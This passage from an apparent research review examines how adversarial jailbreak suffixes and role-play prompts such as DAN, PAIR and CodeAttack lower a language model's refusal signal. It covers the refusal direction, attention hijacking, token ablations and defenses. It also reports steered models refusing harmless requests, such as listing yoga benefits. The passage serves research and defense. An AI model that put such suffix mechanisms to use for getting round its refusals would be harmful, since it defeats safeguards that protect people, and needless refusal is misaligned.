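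Networks appear to store many more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap a little, which researchers call *superposition*. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, point out that Llama 3 8B, an open language model, uses 4,096 dimensions to choose among more than 128,000 tokens.

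The overlap means that every feature slightly affects the readings of others. If feature *i* has strength *a<sub>i</sub>* and direction **v**<sub>i</sub>, then the network's reading of feature *j* is

$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(\mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_j)$$

The first term is the feature itself and the rest is interference. On ordinary inputs, few features are active at once and the interference is small. But suppose that 100 unrelated features each overlap with feature *j* by 0.1, and an attacker raises each of them by 0.1. Together they contribute 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so the network represents feature *j* as fully present when it is absent. The changes would look like noise to a person, because the 100 features have nothing in common except where the network stores them.

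*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) suggested a link between superposition and adversarial examples but was cautious about how much superposition matters in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, proposed that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to represent 100 features with only 20 units and controlled the amount of superposition by making the features rarer or more common in the data. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to attack. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, so superposition and robustness seem to affect each other.

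The evidence from a full-sized image classifier is less direct, because nobody can deliberately vary superposition in one. Gorton and Lewis used a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the classifier's activity into separate features. This worked better for adversarially trained classifiers, which suggests that their features overlap less. Attacked pictures also activated more features than clean ones, with 2.8 times as many in the last stage of the network under the stronger of two attacks. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that these measurements are proxies for superposition and that the results may have other causes. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise describes the evidence for such explanations as ranging from models whose features are known to indirect measurements in trained networks.

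Stevinson and colleagues make the more modest claim that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but is not the only cause. When their small networks had a dimension for every category, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When categories had to share dimensions, attacks succeeded and took almost exactly the form predicted from the overlaps. The overlaps also determined how often attacks transferred between networks. The rate was 5% when the data left each network free to arrange its features differently, and 98% when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on all of them.

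In image classifiers, the fit was closer when the features had less room. Stevinson and colleagues compared attacks' side effects on other categories with the side effects that the overlaps predicted. With ten categories squeezed into two dimensions, the correlation was 0.89, but that classifier got only 58.7% of ordinary pictures right. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. Without building in a narrow layer, they got correlations of up to 0.79 by using a common training technique that makes a network rely on fewer dimensions.

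Superposition falls somewhere between a feature and a bug. The attack activates useful features, and Gorton and Lewis think this is why Ilyas and colleagues could train a working classifier on mislabelled pictures. But the attack reaches those features through overlaps that are an accident of how the network stores them. If the same thing happens in language models, a word such as "astronomers" could weaken a refusal because its direction overlaps with an unrelated one, even if no text has ever linked astronomers to compliance. Both groups ran their experiments on small networks and image classifiers, so this explanation remains a conjecture for suffixes.

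### What the view claims about suffixes

Applied to text, the hypothesis of Ilyas and colleagues is that a suffix works because it contains patterns that the model learned from real data and that people do not notice. For example, if requests surrounded by brackets and markup came mostly from technical forums, where somebody usually answered, brackets would predict an answer. A model trained on that text would then be more likely to answer after seeing brackets, even though no reader would think of them as a sign of helpfulness and they wouldn't express a request.

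The older trigger word "nobody" is a clear case of this. Models had learned to link it with contradiction, which was useful in their training data, and an attacker could exploit the link by adding that single word. People could understand the pattern once researchers had pointed it out, but they wouldn't use it to judge whether two sentences conflict.

The feature view fits the jailbreak that Geiping and colleagues built without any letters better than the instruction view does, because a string of brackets and slashes can resemble the punctuation in a certain kind of document. It also fits Zou and colleagues' remark that making a model begin with an affirmative phrase switches it into a kind of "mode" in which it goes on to answer. A cue about the type of text could plausibly do the same. The view also offers a reason why suffixes transfer between models. Zou and colleagues suggest that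 their suffixes may have worked so well on GPT models because Vicuna, which they used in the search, had learned from ChatGPT's answers.

Glitch tokens are as much a problem for this view as for the instruction view, because a token the model has hardly seen can't have predicted much. Its effect more likely comes from where its direction happens to lie, which would make it a bug or a case of superposition.

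A text version of the experiment with mislabelled pictures would help settle the matter. Researchers could add strings to positive film reviews that make a classifier call them negative, label them "negative", and do the reverse with negative reviews. They would then train a new classifier on this data and test it on ordinary reviews. If the strings contained only quirks of the first classifier, the new one would learn from the reviews themselves and get most ordinary reviews wrong. If it did much better than chance, the strings would have to share something with real reviews. The researchers would need to ban obvious words such as "awful" from the strings, or the result would be trivial. In related work, researchers have fine-tuned models on unnatural versions of instructions.

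### Where the comparison with images strains

The definition of a non-robust feature relies on a set of changes, Δ, that are too small to matter to a person. A suffix isn't small in this sense, because anyone can see twenty tokens of gibberish at the end of a request, even though the request itself is intact. If Δ included every possible suffix, nearly all features would be non-robust, including those that people understand well. For example, adding "Please answer in French" reverses whatever feature predicts an English reply, and adding "Only joking, it was dreadful" to a film review reverses its apparent verdict. The model should change its output in these cases, so it makes no sense to call the features fragile.

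We could restrict Δ to suffixes that don't change what the request means to a human reader. That is closer to the original idea, but to decide whether "Now write oppositeley" belongs in the set, we would have to know whether it means anything, which is the question in dispute.

A suffix also has no true label to preserve. A picture of a dog still shows a dog after the attack, so "truck" is a mistake, but there is no comparable fact about how a request followed by gibberish continues. For harmful requests, we can use refusal as a substitute label, because the request is as harmful as before and the developer still wants the model to refuse it. But that label reflects what the model ought to do, and the formula for usefulness requires an outcome that features can predict in data. We don't have even a substitute label for an autoprompt that makes a model continue a children's story.

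It is also unclear which data the label should come from. A language model first learns to predict a vast amount of ordinary text and then learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. A pattern might help predict "Sure, here is" in the first set but be useless in the second, or absent from it. On the feature view, safety training would then have failed to remove an association that the model had learned earlier. That seems plausible to me, but Ilyas and colleagues tested a different claim, using a single dataset that supplied both the features and the labels.

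Zou and colleagues contrasted suffixes that have some readable structure with attacks on images, which usually mean nothing to people. If suffixes were the textual form of non-robust features, readable fragments would be surprising. One answer is that a search in text can only use tokens, many of which are words that already have meanings, while pixels have none. Readable words could therefore turn up even if the model responded only to hidden statistics, though this would not explain a whole phrase that matches the objective.

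The contrast is also less sharp than it seems. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, discusses an experiment in which people looked at adversarial images and guessed which label a computer would choose. They did well above chance on most of the images, so some image attacks contain things that people can pick up when asked the right question. The paper suggests that we may miss the rest because our eyes are not sharp enough, or because we cannot grasp fine patterns spread across a whole picture. Neither reason applies easily to a suffix, since we can see every character in it and miss any pattern only because we don't know the statistics of the training text.

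### A feature need not say anything

A phrase can be a feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, meaning that it helps to predict what follows, without being an instruction. A language model that reads "Once upon a time" will probably continue with a fairy tale, because texts that begin this way usually do. "Write me a fairy tale" is also a feature in this sense, but it leads to a similar result because it is an instruction.

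The feature view and the instruction view are compatible, because any instruction that a model follows is also a pattern that predicts its output. The feature view is distinct only if it includes the claim that people wouldn't recognize the pattern, or that the pattern works without anyone having to understand it. Otherwise, we would learn little more from finding features in a suffix than that the model reacts to it.

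A leaked word in the suffix, such as "Sure", helps to predict the same word in the answer, whether or not anybody has asked for it. Features can also have broad effects. Some suffixes impose a style of response even on harmless requests, and a cue about the type of document could do this without specifying any style.

Paraphrasing is one way to test whether a model follows a phrase as an instruction or responds only to its wording. An instruction should survive a change of wording, so asking for a fairy tale with "Compose a fairy tale for me" works about as well as other phrasings. "At some point in the past" means much the same as "Once upon a time", but it is a far weaker sign of a fairy tale. Negation is another test. A model that follows the instruction "Do not begin with Sure" should avoid the word, while a model that responds only to the presence of "Sure" would become more likely to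 use it. Both tests could be applied to the fragment from Zou and colleagues by replacing "reiterate the first sentence" with "repeat the opening line", or with "never repeat the opening line", and leaving the rest of the suffix alone. If the paraphrase worked and the negated version failed, the phrase would be acting as an instruction. If both failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the search tunes all the tokens of a suffix together and almost any replacement might break it.

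## The view that suffixes switch off refusal without saying anything

An ablation can show that a suffix needs its tokens, but not that the tokens mean anything. They may be like the teeth of a key, which are necessary but carry no message. On this view, the suffix pushes the model out of the internal state that leads to a refusal, and the model then answers the request much as it would any other. The readable fragments are accidents or pieces of the target text that leaked into the suffix.

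An advantage of this view is that researchers can check it inside the model. They have found a quantity in chat models that controls refusal, and suffixes lower it.

### The refusal direction

If a network stores a feature as a direction in the space of its activations, there may be one for refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues looked for it in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the last few tokens before the answer. These tokens belong to the chat template, the fixed markers that show the model where the user's message ends and its own answer begins. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

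$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{x}_i^{\text{harmful}} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{x}_j^{\text{harmless}}$$

Here **x** is the activation for one instruction. Averaging removes most of what is specific to individual instructions, such as their topics, and leaves what differs between the two groups. The researchers computed a candidate for every layer and template token, then used additional instructions to choose the one that controlled refusal best while changing little else.

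Suppose, with invented numbers, that an activation has only two coordinates, which average (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The refusal direction is the difference between these averages, (3, 4), which has length 5. To find how strongly an activation points in that direction, we multiply their matching coordinates, add the results and divide by 5. The average harmful request scores (4 × 3 + 5 × 4) / 5 = 6.4 and the average harmless one scores 1.4. If a suffix moved a harmful request to (5, −1), its score would fall to 2.2, close to that of a harmless request, although the activation as a whole would resemble neither average.

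In 13 open chat models, Arditi and colleagues tested whether the direction that separates the two groups also controls refusal. When they erased it from the activations, the models answered many harmful requests that they normally refused. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests. For example, one refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

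The "refusal direction" is named for what it does. Arditi and colleagues point out that it could represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing we have a word for. It also probably doesn't account for all of refusal. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) treats it as the dominant axis of a space with several dimensions.

### Suffixes lower the refusal signal

Arditi and colleagues tested how a suffix affects this direction by running Qwen 1.8B Chat on 128 harmful instructions that it normally refused. They ran each instruction alone, with the suffix containing "astronomers sind ihrer", and with a random string of the same length. The refusal signal was high for the plain instructions and stayed high with the random strings. With the suffix, it fell almost to the level of harmless instructions.

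The random strings rule out the idea that any gibberish after a request will weaken the signal. But the experiment covers only one suffix on one small model, and Arditi and colleagues say it doesn't fully explain how suffixes work.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four models and tried them on requests that the search had not used. For each request and suffix pair, they measured how far the suffix moved the activation away from refusal, which they call the push, and how far it moved the activation at right angles to the refusal direction (the sideways shift). In the invented example above, the push is 6.4 − 2.2 = 4.2 and the sideways shift is 4.4.

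Suffixes with a stronger push succeeded more often on all four models. When the push was one standard deviation stronger, the odds of success were about 3.6 times as high on Llama 3.2 and about 35 times as high on Llama 2. The sideways shift predicted success less consistently. When Ball and colleagues considered both measurements together with the request's own refusal score, a larger sideways shift went with more success on two models and less on the other two. These factors explained 69% of the variation in success on Qwen 2.5 but only 19% on Llama 3.2, so on some models much of the variation must come from something else.

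These are correlations, but interventions also provide some evidence. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* reports a defense for Falcon-Mamba that amplifies the refusal direction whenever a detector flags a request as harmful. The defense cut the success rate of GCG suffixes from 22% to 6% on 100 requests. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) used the refusal direction for attacks, searching for suffixes by their effect on that direction instead of on a target text.

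### How a suffix takes over the final tokens

Arditi and colleagues traced the drop in the refusal signal to attention, the process by which a model brings information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head weights the earlier tokens to set how much information it takes from each. They picked the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful instructions. These heads normally attended to the request, but adding the suffix shifted their attention to the suffix, and their contribution to refusal fell sharply. Random strings didn't shift their attention in this way.

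In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif examined the same process in about 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. To trace the suffix's influence, they first took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked later parts of the text, one at a time, from attending to the suffix. Nearly every attack failed when they blocked the template tokens just before the answer. Blocking other parts made an attack fail only occasionally.

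The suffix might use this path only to make the answer begin with "Sure". To check, the researchers supplied an affirmative opening themselves and cut the path again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed. This is hard to explain if a suffix is just a garbled request to begin with "Sure", since the supplied opening would make that request redundant, but less so if it is also a request for something else.

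Ben-Tov and colleagues then tried the reverse. They paired failed attacks with successful ones on the same request and copied the attention output at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one. The failed suffix was still in the prompt, but in most cases the model now complied. So a change at a handful of tokens is usually enough to make the attack work, and the model doesn't need to keep attending to the successful suffix as it answers.

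To measure how much of the final state comes from the suffix, they used a dominance score. At each layer, the attention output at the last template token is a sum of contributions **y**<sub>i</sub> from the tokens up to that point. Call the sum **Y**. The dominance of a stretch of text *T* is

$$D(T) = \frac{\left(\sum_{i \in T}\mathbf{y}_i\right)\cdot \mathbf{Y}}{\lVert\mathbf{Y}\rVert^2}$$

which is the share of **Y** that comes from *T*. In another invented example, the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request (0, 1) and the template (1, 1). The total is (4, 3), with a squared length of 25. The suffix's dominance is (3 × 4 + 1 × 3) / 25 = 0.6, while the request has 0.12 and the template 0.28.

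Ben-Tov and colleagues compared GCG suffixes with random text, pointless remarks, formatting instructions and hand-written demands for a cooperative answer. The GCG suffixes were over 1.5 times as dominant as any of these, and successful ones left the request with very little influence. In one example, the request's influence began to fade after the seventh layer, and the suffix dominated from about the fifteenth. The model could still answer on topic, presumably because it can attend to the request again once it starts answering.

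Dominance also helps explain why some suffixes work on many requests. The researchers optimized each suffix for a single request, yet most succeeded on more than 2% of 741 harmful instructions, and the best succeeded on 20% to 60%. They call this share the suffix's universality. Across 350 suffixes, universality had a rank correlation of 0.55 with dominance at the layer where the link was clearest. That correlation is moderate, but the most universal suffixes were consistently among the most dominant. The pattern also held among only the attacks that the model refused, so high dominance is not simply a by-product of compliance.

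The researchers used this finding to build a defense. They ranked the contributions from the user's text to the template tokens by attention weight and scaled the top 1% down to a tenth of their original size. On three models, this reduced the success rate of a set of GCG attacks from 60% to between 9% and 24%, while scores on ordinary tests dropped by about two points at most.

All this fits the idea that a suffix switches off refusal by drawing the model's attention away from the request. The idea fits universal suffixes especially well, because a suffix that works this way doesn't have to be about the request. But attention can't be the only way suffixes work, because GCG suffixes sometimes worked on Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention heads.

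### Inputs that safety training may have missed

People who favor this view often add that safety training doesn't cover such unusual inputs. Developers mostly use requests in ordinary language to train a model to refuse, so it learns to refuse text that looks like those requests. The training has little influence on how the model responds to a string of broken words and brackets, so the search only has to find a string that the model has a weak tendency to refuse.

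The evidence for this view is mostly indirect. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave three chat models plainly worded harmful requests but left out the template tokens that normally follow the user's message. Refusals fell from 100% to 85.3% on Llama 2, from 98% to 81.3% on Qwen2 and from 96% to 58.9% on Llama 3. The requests were as clear as before, so refusal must depend partly on familiar formatting. Researchers have also found that harmful target texts are no harder to elicit with optimized strings than harmless ones, as we would expect if safety training had little effect on how models respond to such strings.

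However, the random strings that Arditi and colleagues added were also unlike ordinary requests, and Qwen's refusal signal stayed high, so strangeness alone is not enough to lower it. Gaps in the training may explain why the search can find a suffix that works, but not why that suffix works and an equally strange one doesn't.

### Readable prompts lower the refusal signal too

The main objection to this view is that a suffix could switch off refusal and still carry meaning. Every instruction that a model follows works by changing its activations. "Answer in French" draws the model's attention and strengthens whatever direction represents French, but it is still an instruction. Similarly, finding that a suffix reduces activation along the refusal direction explains how the model comes to comply, but not whether it complies because of something it read in the suffix.

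We can see this in attacks whose meaning nobody disputes. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, studied prompts that surround a harmful request with a persona, a scenario and instructions for the answer, all in plain language. They paired each request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then measured how differently the model represented the two, both at the words of the request and at the template tokens that introduce the answer. A score near 1 means the difference is as strong as without the role-play, and a score near 0 means it has almost disappeared.

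In successful attacks, the difference stayed strong at the request but weakened where the answer begins. It was weaker there when the role-play had overcome a refusal than when the model still refused. Reversing some of the internal changes restored refusal, so those changes helped cause the compliance. The parts of the role-play also depended on each other, and a part that did little alone could matter a great deal alongside the others. Because parts of a readable prompt can depend on each other in this way, a suffix that fails when one token is deleted does not necessarily work like a key.

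Simply rewording a request can have a similar effect. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examined harmful requests that had been paraphrased to look harmless. Features linked to refusal were much less active than for the original request when the paraphrase succeeded, but hardly changed when it failed.

A low refusal signal is therefore weak evidence that the suffix carries no message. Arditi and colleagues chose the direction because it controls refusal, so we should expect roughly this result from any successful jailbreak. High dominance is also weak evidence, because an instruction that strongly influenced the model would score high too. The score measures how much the suffix contributes to the final state, and Ben-Tov and colleagues leave open which directions that contribution strengthens.

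### How readable and unreadable attacks differ inside the model

Unreadable suffixes and readable attacks might still affect a model's internal representations differently. Zhao and colleagues compared GCG suffixes with persuasive rewordings of the request and with prompts that wrap it in a story or a set of rules. They also separated harmfulness from refusal, which a refusal direction can conflate. Models represent whether a request is harmful mainly at the end of the user's text, and whether to refuse it mainly at the end of the chat template.

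To show that the harmfulness and refusal directions are distinct, Zhao and colleagues gave a model harmless instructions, each followed by a question about whether the instruction could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Strengthening the harmfulness direction pushed it towards "Certainly", which means it now treated the instruction as harmful. Strengthening the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". This distinction may also explain a disagreement in earlier work. One group found that suffixes barely change a model's representation of harm, while Arditi and colleagues found a large drop in refusal, but the two groups may have been measuring different things.

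Zhao and colleagues then looked at attacks that had succeeded and checked how often the model still represented the text as harmful.

| Model | GCG suffixes | Persuasion | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 41.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

The suffixes didn't work by making the requests seem harmless to the model, which fits the idea that they switch off refusal without changing how the model assesses the requests. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) likewise found that much of a model's response to harmful content persists during an attack. In the earlier layers of Llama 3 8B, 80 attention heads that respond to such content remained stable and 38 shifted.

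But the templates, which people can read, did the same as the suffixes on both Llama models. The difference in the table seems to be between attacks that rewrite the request and attacks that leave its wording alone. A persuasive rewording can hide the harm, whereas adding gibberish after a request leaves the harmful wording where the model can still detect it. Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens text for harm, flagged nearly all of the successful suffix attacks but fewer than one in five of the persuasive ones.

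Readable attacks also differ from one another, so there is no typical pattern of effects for suffixes to match or depart from. *HARC* (2026) compared DAN, a well-known role-play prompt, with PAIR, in which one language model writes persuasive prompts for another, and CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task. DAN lowered the refusal signal while the model was reading the prompt but didn't change the harmfulness signal. PAIR lowered the harmfulness signal and raised the refusal signal, while CodeAttack lowered both. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), poems and distracting extra tasks reduced the harmfulness signal more than other attacks did, but they weren't the most successful.

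Alternatively, the attacks may use different parts of the model. *ASGuard* (2025) lists vulnerable attention heads separately for GCG suffixes, requests rephrased in the past tense, and requests rewritten in logical notation. Separate lists wouldn't settle whether suffixes carry meaning, though, because two clear instructions can also rely on different heads.

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, come closer to testing how a model interprets a suffix. They had language models write pairs of stories that contrast a concept with its opposite, and used the difference in average activations to find directions for 1,036 concepts. GCG suffixes shifted activations along several safety-related directions, and steering against these shifts suppressed harmful answers without making the model refuse more harmless requests. In Qwen3-8B, one of the shifted concepts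 was labeled "ciphered-request fulfillment". If the model treats the gibberish as something like a coded request, the suffix does more than switch off refusal. But the label comes from a fixed list, so it may only be the closest match for a state unrelated to codes.

### A comparison that would separate the two views

The fairest comparison would attach readable and unreadable suffixes to the same unaltered requests. The hand-written demands in the dominance experiment come close, and they were much less dominant than GCG suffixes. But a search had tuned the GCG suffixes for their effect, so the gap may reflect the tuning rather than the lack of readable words. Researchers would need to match the two kinds of suffix for how often they succeed and how far they lower the refusal signal.

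Researchers could then look at everything else the suffix changes. If it only switches off refusal, reducing the model's activation along the refusal direction by the same amount, without any suffix, should produce much the same answers. If it also carries an instruction, the answers produced with the suffix should contain something extra, such as a restatement of the request at the start.

In the activations, a message would have to show up mostly in the sideways shift, the part of the change unrelated to refusal. Ball and colleagues measured only the size of that shift, but its direction is more informative. Researchers could optimize one group of suffixes to make the model restate the request and another to make it open with, say, a numbered list. Before looking at the suffixes, they would write a plain instruction for each aim. If each group shifted the activations in the same direction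 as its matching instruction, and not the other one, it would be hard to maintain that the suffixes carry no meaning.

The comparison would have to use activations from the suffix itself, before the template tokens. By the last template token, the model is already computing its first words, so two inputs that lead to the same opening may have similar activations there even if they don't share a meaning. Failing to find a match would also be less conclusive than finding one, since the suffix might carry an instruction that nobody had thought to write down for comparison.

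## Which tokens in an optimized string do the work

If the readable part of an optimized string causes its effect, deleting that part should weaken the effect more than deleting the gibberish around it. Two studies from 2024 ran ablations on hundreds of strings. In both, the optimized string was the whole prompt and was meant to make a model produce a particular text, so there was no separate request for the model to refuse.

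### Deleting tokens

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) had Pythia-6.9B, an open model without chat or safety training, continue unfinished Wikipedia sentences averaging about 39 tokens. For each sentence, they then searched for a ten-token autoprompt that made the model produce exactly the same continuation. This gave them 208 sets of an original passage, an autoprompt and a continuation of about eight tokens. The autoprompt is the "evil twin", gibberish that has the same effect on the model as a normal text. The term comes from *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2024).

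To find out which tokens an autoprompt needs, Rakotonirina and colleagues deleted each one in turn and looked for a shorter version with the same continuation. They repeated this until every further deletion changed the continuation. They could shorten 73.2% of the autoprompts, by 2.6 tokens on average, and they call the removed tokens *prunable*. Across all the autoprompts, an average of 1.9 tokens in ten (0.732 × 2.6), or about a fifth of the text, could be removed without changing the continuation.

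One of the autoprompts makes Pythia write "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." The tokens "proper", "SP" and "184" could be removed without changing this output, but "pulls", "Ryan", "critics", "embry" and an opening quotation mark could not. The original passage named a film critic and ended with "wrote," followed by a quotation mark, so "critics" and the quotation mark do roughly what the original words did. It is hard to see what "embry" contributes.

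Prunable tokens probably just fill out the string's fixed length, and they account for some of its visible noise. Digits, punctuation, bits of code and unusual characters made up 46.6% of the prunable tokens and 24.1% of the rest. But the tokens left after pruning were still far from forming a sentence.

The share of autoprompts that the researchers could shorten varied between models. It was 86% for a larger Pythia model, 60% for three others, and 27% for OLMo-7B-Instruct, the only one of the six models trained to follow instructions. For OLMo-7B-Instruct, they removed an average of only 0.4 tokens per autoprompt, so almost every token was needed. This model is the most similar to the chatbots that attackers target, but the result rests on 104 autoprompts and may not hold for chat models in general.

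### The last token

The last token of an autoprompt could almost never be pruned. It also tended to fit the continuation grammatically, even when nothing before it did. One autoprompt ends in "where" and leads to "he was arrested and imprisoned in the Tower of London". Another ends in "during" and leads to "the American Revolutionary War".

Rakotonirina and colleagues confirmed this pattern by counting how often pairs of neighboring tokens occur in the Pile, Pythia's training data. Most pairs inside the autoprompts never occur there, but the pair formed by the autoprompt's last token and the continuation's first token is about as common as a pair in ordinary text.

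Melamed and colleagues found a similar imbalance in their 2025 study of optimized prompts. They removed one token at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. One token usually had a far greater effect than the others, and in models without chat training it was most often punctuation. In the string that begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw", the final full stop scored 16.2 on this measure, "Bee" scored 2.8 and the third most influential token scored 0.7. In the ordinary sentence that this string imitates, the full stop also had a large effect, scoring 14.8. But the subject, "Tom", scored 7.7, so content mattered more in the sentence than in the gibberish.

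This result may not apply to jailbreak suffixes. In these continuation experiments, the last token comes directly before the model's output. In a chatbot, template tokens separate the suffix from the answer, so the last token of the suffix doesn't need to lead directly into the answer.

### Fillers and key tokens

Rakotonirina and colleagues then tried replacing each remaining token in the shortened autoprompts with each of 10,000 common tokens. For 76.4% of the tokens, at least one substitute left the continuation unchanged. The average number of such substitutes was 302.8, but the median was only 15, because a minority of tokens had a great many.

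The researchers call a token with many substitutes a *filler* and a token with few a *key token*. Together with the prunable tokens and the last token, this makes four kinds:

| Kind of token | Effect of deleting it | Effect of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Prunable | None | Not tested, since it was already gone |
| Filler | Changes the continuation | None for many unrelated substitutes |
| Key | Changes the continuation | None for a few substitutes, often related in meaning |
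| Last | Almost always changes the continuation | Almost always changes the continuation |

A filler token must be present, but many other tokens can replace it without changing the output. Common substitutes include numbers and surnames such as "Moore" and "Smith". Rakotonirina and colleagues suggest that a number may be needed to signal a quantity or date, although the exact figure doesn't matter, and that a surname may similarly stand for a typical person. Some fillers may also just keep other tokens in the right positions. Fillers are replaceable only in a relative sense, since even 302.8 substitutes are only 3% of the tokens that the researchers tried, and most replacements did change the output.

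The substitutes for key tokens tend to be related in meaning to the tokens they replace. "Irish" can replace "Ireland", and "Iran" can replace "Tehran". Other pairs are more loosely related, such as "then" for "before". This suggests that the model uses what these words mean, but it isn't conclusive, because language models represent related words in similar ways. "Irish" might well have the same effect as "Ireland" even if that effect had nothing to do with the country.

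Tokens that looked like language were harder to replace than symbols, digits and the like, with a median of 9 substitutes compared with 73.5. But the two groups overlapped. About a third of the language-like tokens had more than 50 substitutes, and nearly half of the others had 50 or fewer. Keeping only the language-like parts of an autoprompt would therefore keep some filler and remove some tokens that are hard to replace.

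### From Phoenix to Toronto

Replacements that change the continuation slightly are better evidence of meaning. One autoprompt contains "Phoenix" among fragments such as "fecture" and "Latino", and ends in "effectively". Pythia continues it with "making it the largest city in Arizona". Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the continuation to "making it the largest city in Canada".

Neither "Arizona" nor "Canada" is in the autoprompt, so the model must have used what it had learned about where the two cities are. The rest of the string seems to set up the phrase "making it the largest city in", and the name of the city determines how it ends. Replacing the city's name changed the output only where a reader would expect it to. If the autoprompt worked only as a whole, like a password, replacing a part should have either broken it or made no difference. Similarly, when "bands" replaced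 "feather" in another autoprompt, "as if they were a single bird" became "a single band".

Only about 3% of replacements changed exactly one word of the continuation. For these, Rakotonirina and colleagues used a program that scores how similar two words are in meaning. The replacement token was closer to the new word in the continuation than to the old one in 59% of cases, compared with 48% for the token it replaced. If the replacement's meaning had no influence, we would expect these figures to be about equal. The 11-point difference supports what the researchers call "traces of compositionality", meaning that the effect of the whole depends partly on the meanings of the parts. But the tendency is weak even in these cases, where it should be easiest to see.

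### Order and human judgment

If key tokens worked like search terms, their order should hardly matter. Rakotonirina and colleagues expected this to hold for every token except the last, so they shuffled the autoprompts. They compared the new continuations with the originals using BLEU, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1. For example, "to sell it to a wealthy collector" scored 0.32 against "to sell it to pay off her debts".

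Shuffling all the tokens in the autoprompts gave an average score of 0.03, and shuffling all but the last token gave 0.06. Both scores are close to zero, so the autoprompts are not just lists of keywords. One reason for the low scores may be that shuffling breaks up words made of several tokens. The autoprompts also show a slight trace of normal word order. When two neighboring tokens in an autoprompt also occur together in the Pile, they appear in their more common order 60.5% of the time.

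The four researchers also tested whether people can tell which tokens matter by labeling almost 2,000 tokens as important or unimportant for the continuation. Those they labeled important had a median of 2 substitutes. For the others, the paper gives a median of 15 in one place and 35 in another, but with either figure, the labels were related to how much the continuation depended on a token. The researchers also agreed with each other fairly well, with all four giving the same label 63.3% of the time on a sample of 50 tokens.

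The labelers could see the continuation, so hindsight helped them. Anyone who knows that the output is a verdict on a film will pick out "critics". The labelers were also experts who had designed the study and may have known to look at the last token. But the replacement experiment tested their choices separately, so the evidence for those choices is more than a plausible story about the string. Readings of jailbreak fragments such as "Now write oppositeley" have not been tested this way.

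### The same tests on ordinary text

Rakotonirina and colleagues ran the same tests on the original Wikipedia passages to see whether normal sentences behaved differently. They could shorten more than 99.5% of the passages without changing the model's continuation, removing an average of 23.8 of 39 tokens, or 61%. One passage ended "appealed to the Government for additional funding, a third", and the model continued with "of which would come from the Treasury". It gave the same continuation without "the Government for", although the shorter text no longer made sense.

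Pruning could remove tokens near the end of the passages as well as at their distant beginnings, and 95% of the passages had prunable tokens among the last ten. Like the autoprompts, the passages contained fillers and key tokens, but their last token was even more important. Shortened passages scored an average of 0.02 when shuffled, about as low as shuffled autoprompts. Rakotonirina and colleagues conclude that autoprompts work through the same simplified processing that models apply to all text. On this account, a model often responds to a few words and the end of the prompt, and the search finds strings that contain little else.

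The comparison shows that a prompt can lose most of its grammar and still work, which makes it less puzzling that ungrammatical autoprompts work. The 61% doesn't mean that natural text is three times as redundant as an autoprompt, because a 39-token passage has more tokens to spare than a ten-token string that a search has already tuned.

*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found that a model processes machine-made and human prompts differently at every stage, and suggested that the model had developed a separate pathway for unnatural text. Melamed and colleagues likewise trained simple classifiers that used the model's activations to distinguish the two kinds of prompt. But erasing the activations that best separated them did similar damage for both kinds in most layers. The model may well process gibberish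 differently and still depend on a few influential tokens in both cases.

### Gibberish that produces exact sentences

Pythia only continues text, whereas adversarial suffixes have to influence chat models. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) studied four chat models, the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna. (Zou here is James Zou, not Andy Zou, who led the work on GCG.) They chose 800 target texts, 200 each from Wikipedia articles, news headlines, company emails and a collection of toxic sentences. For each target and model, they used GCG to look for a 20-token string that would make the model produce the target exactly. They call such strings "LM Babel".

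Tokens shared with the target can't explain most of the strings' effect, at least if we count only exact matches. On average, only about 2 of a string's 20 tokens also occurred in the target. Strings with more shared tokens were hardly more likely to work, and the correlation of 0.06 was not statistically significant.

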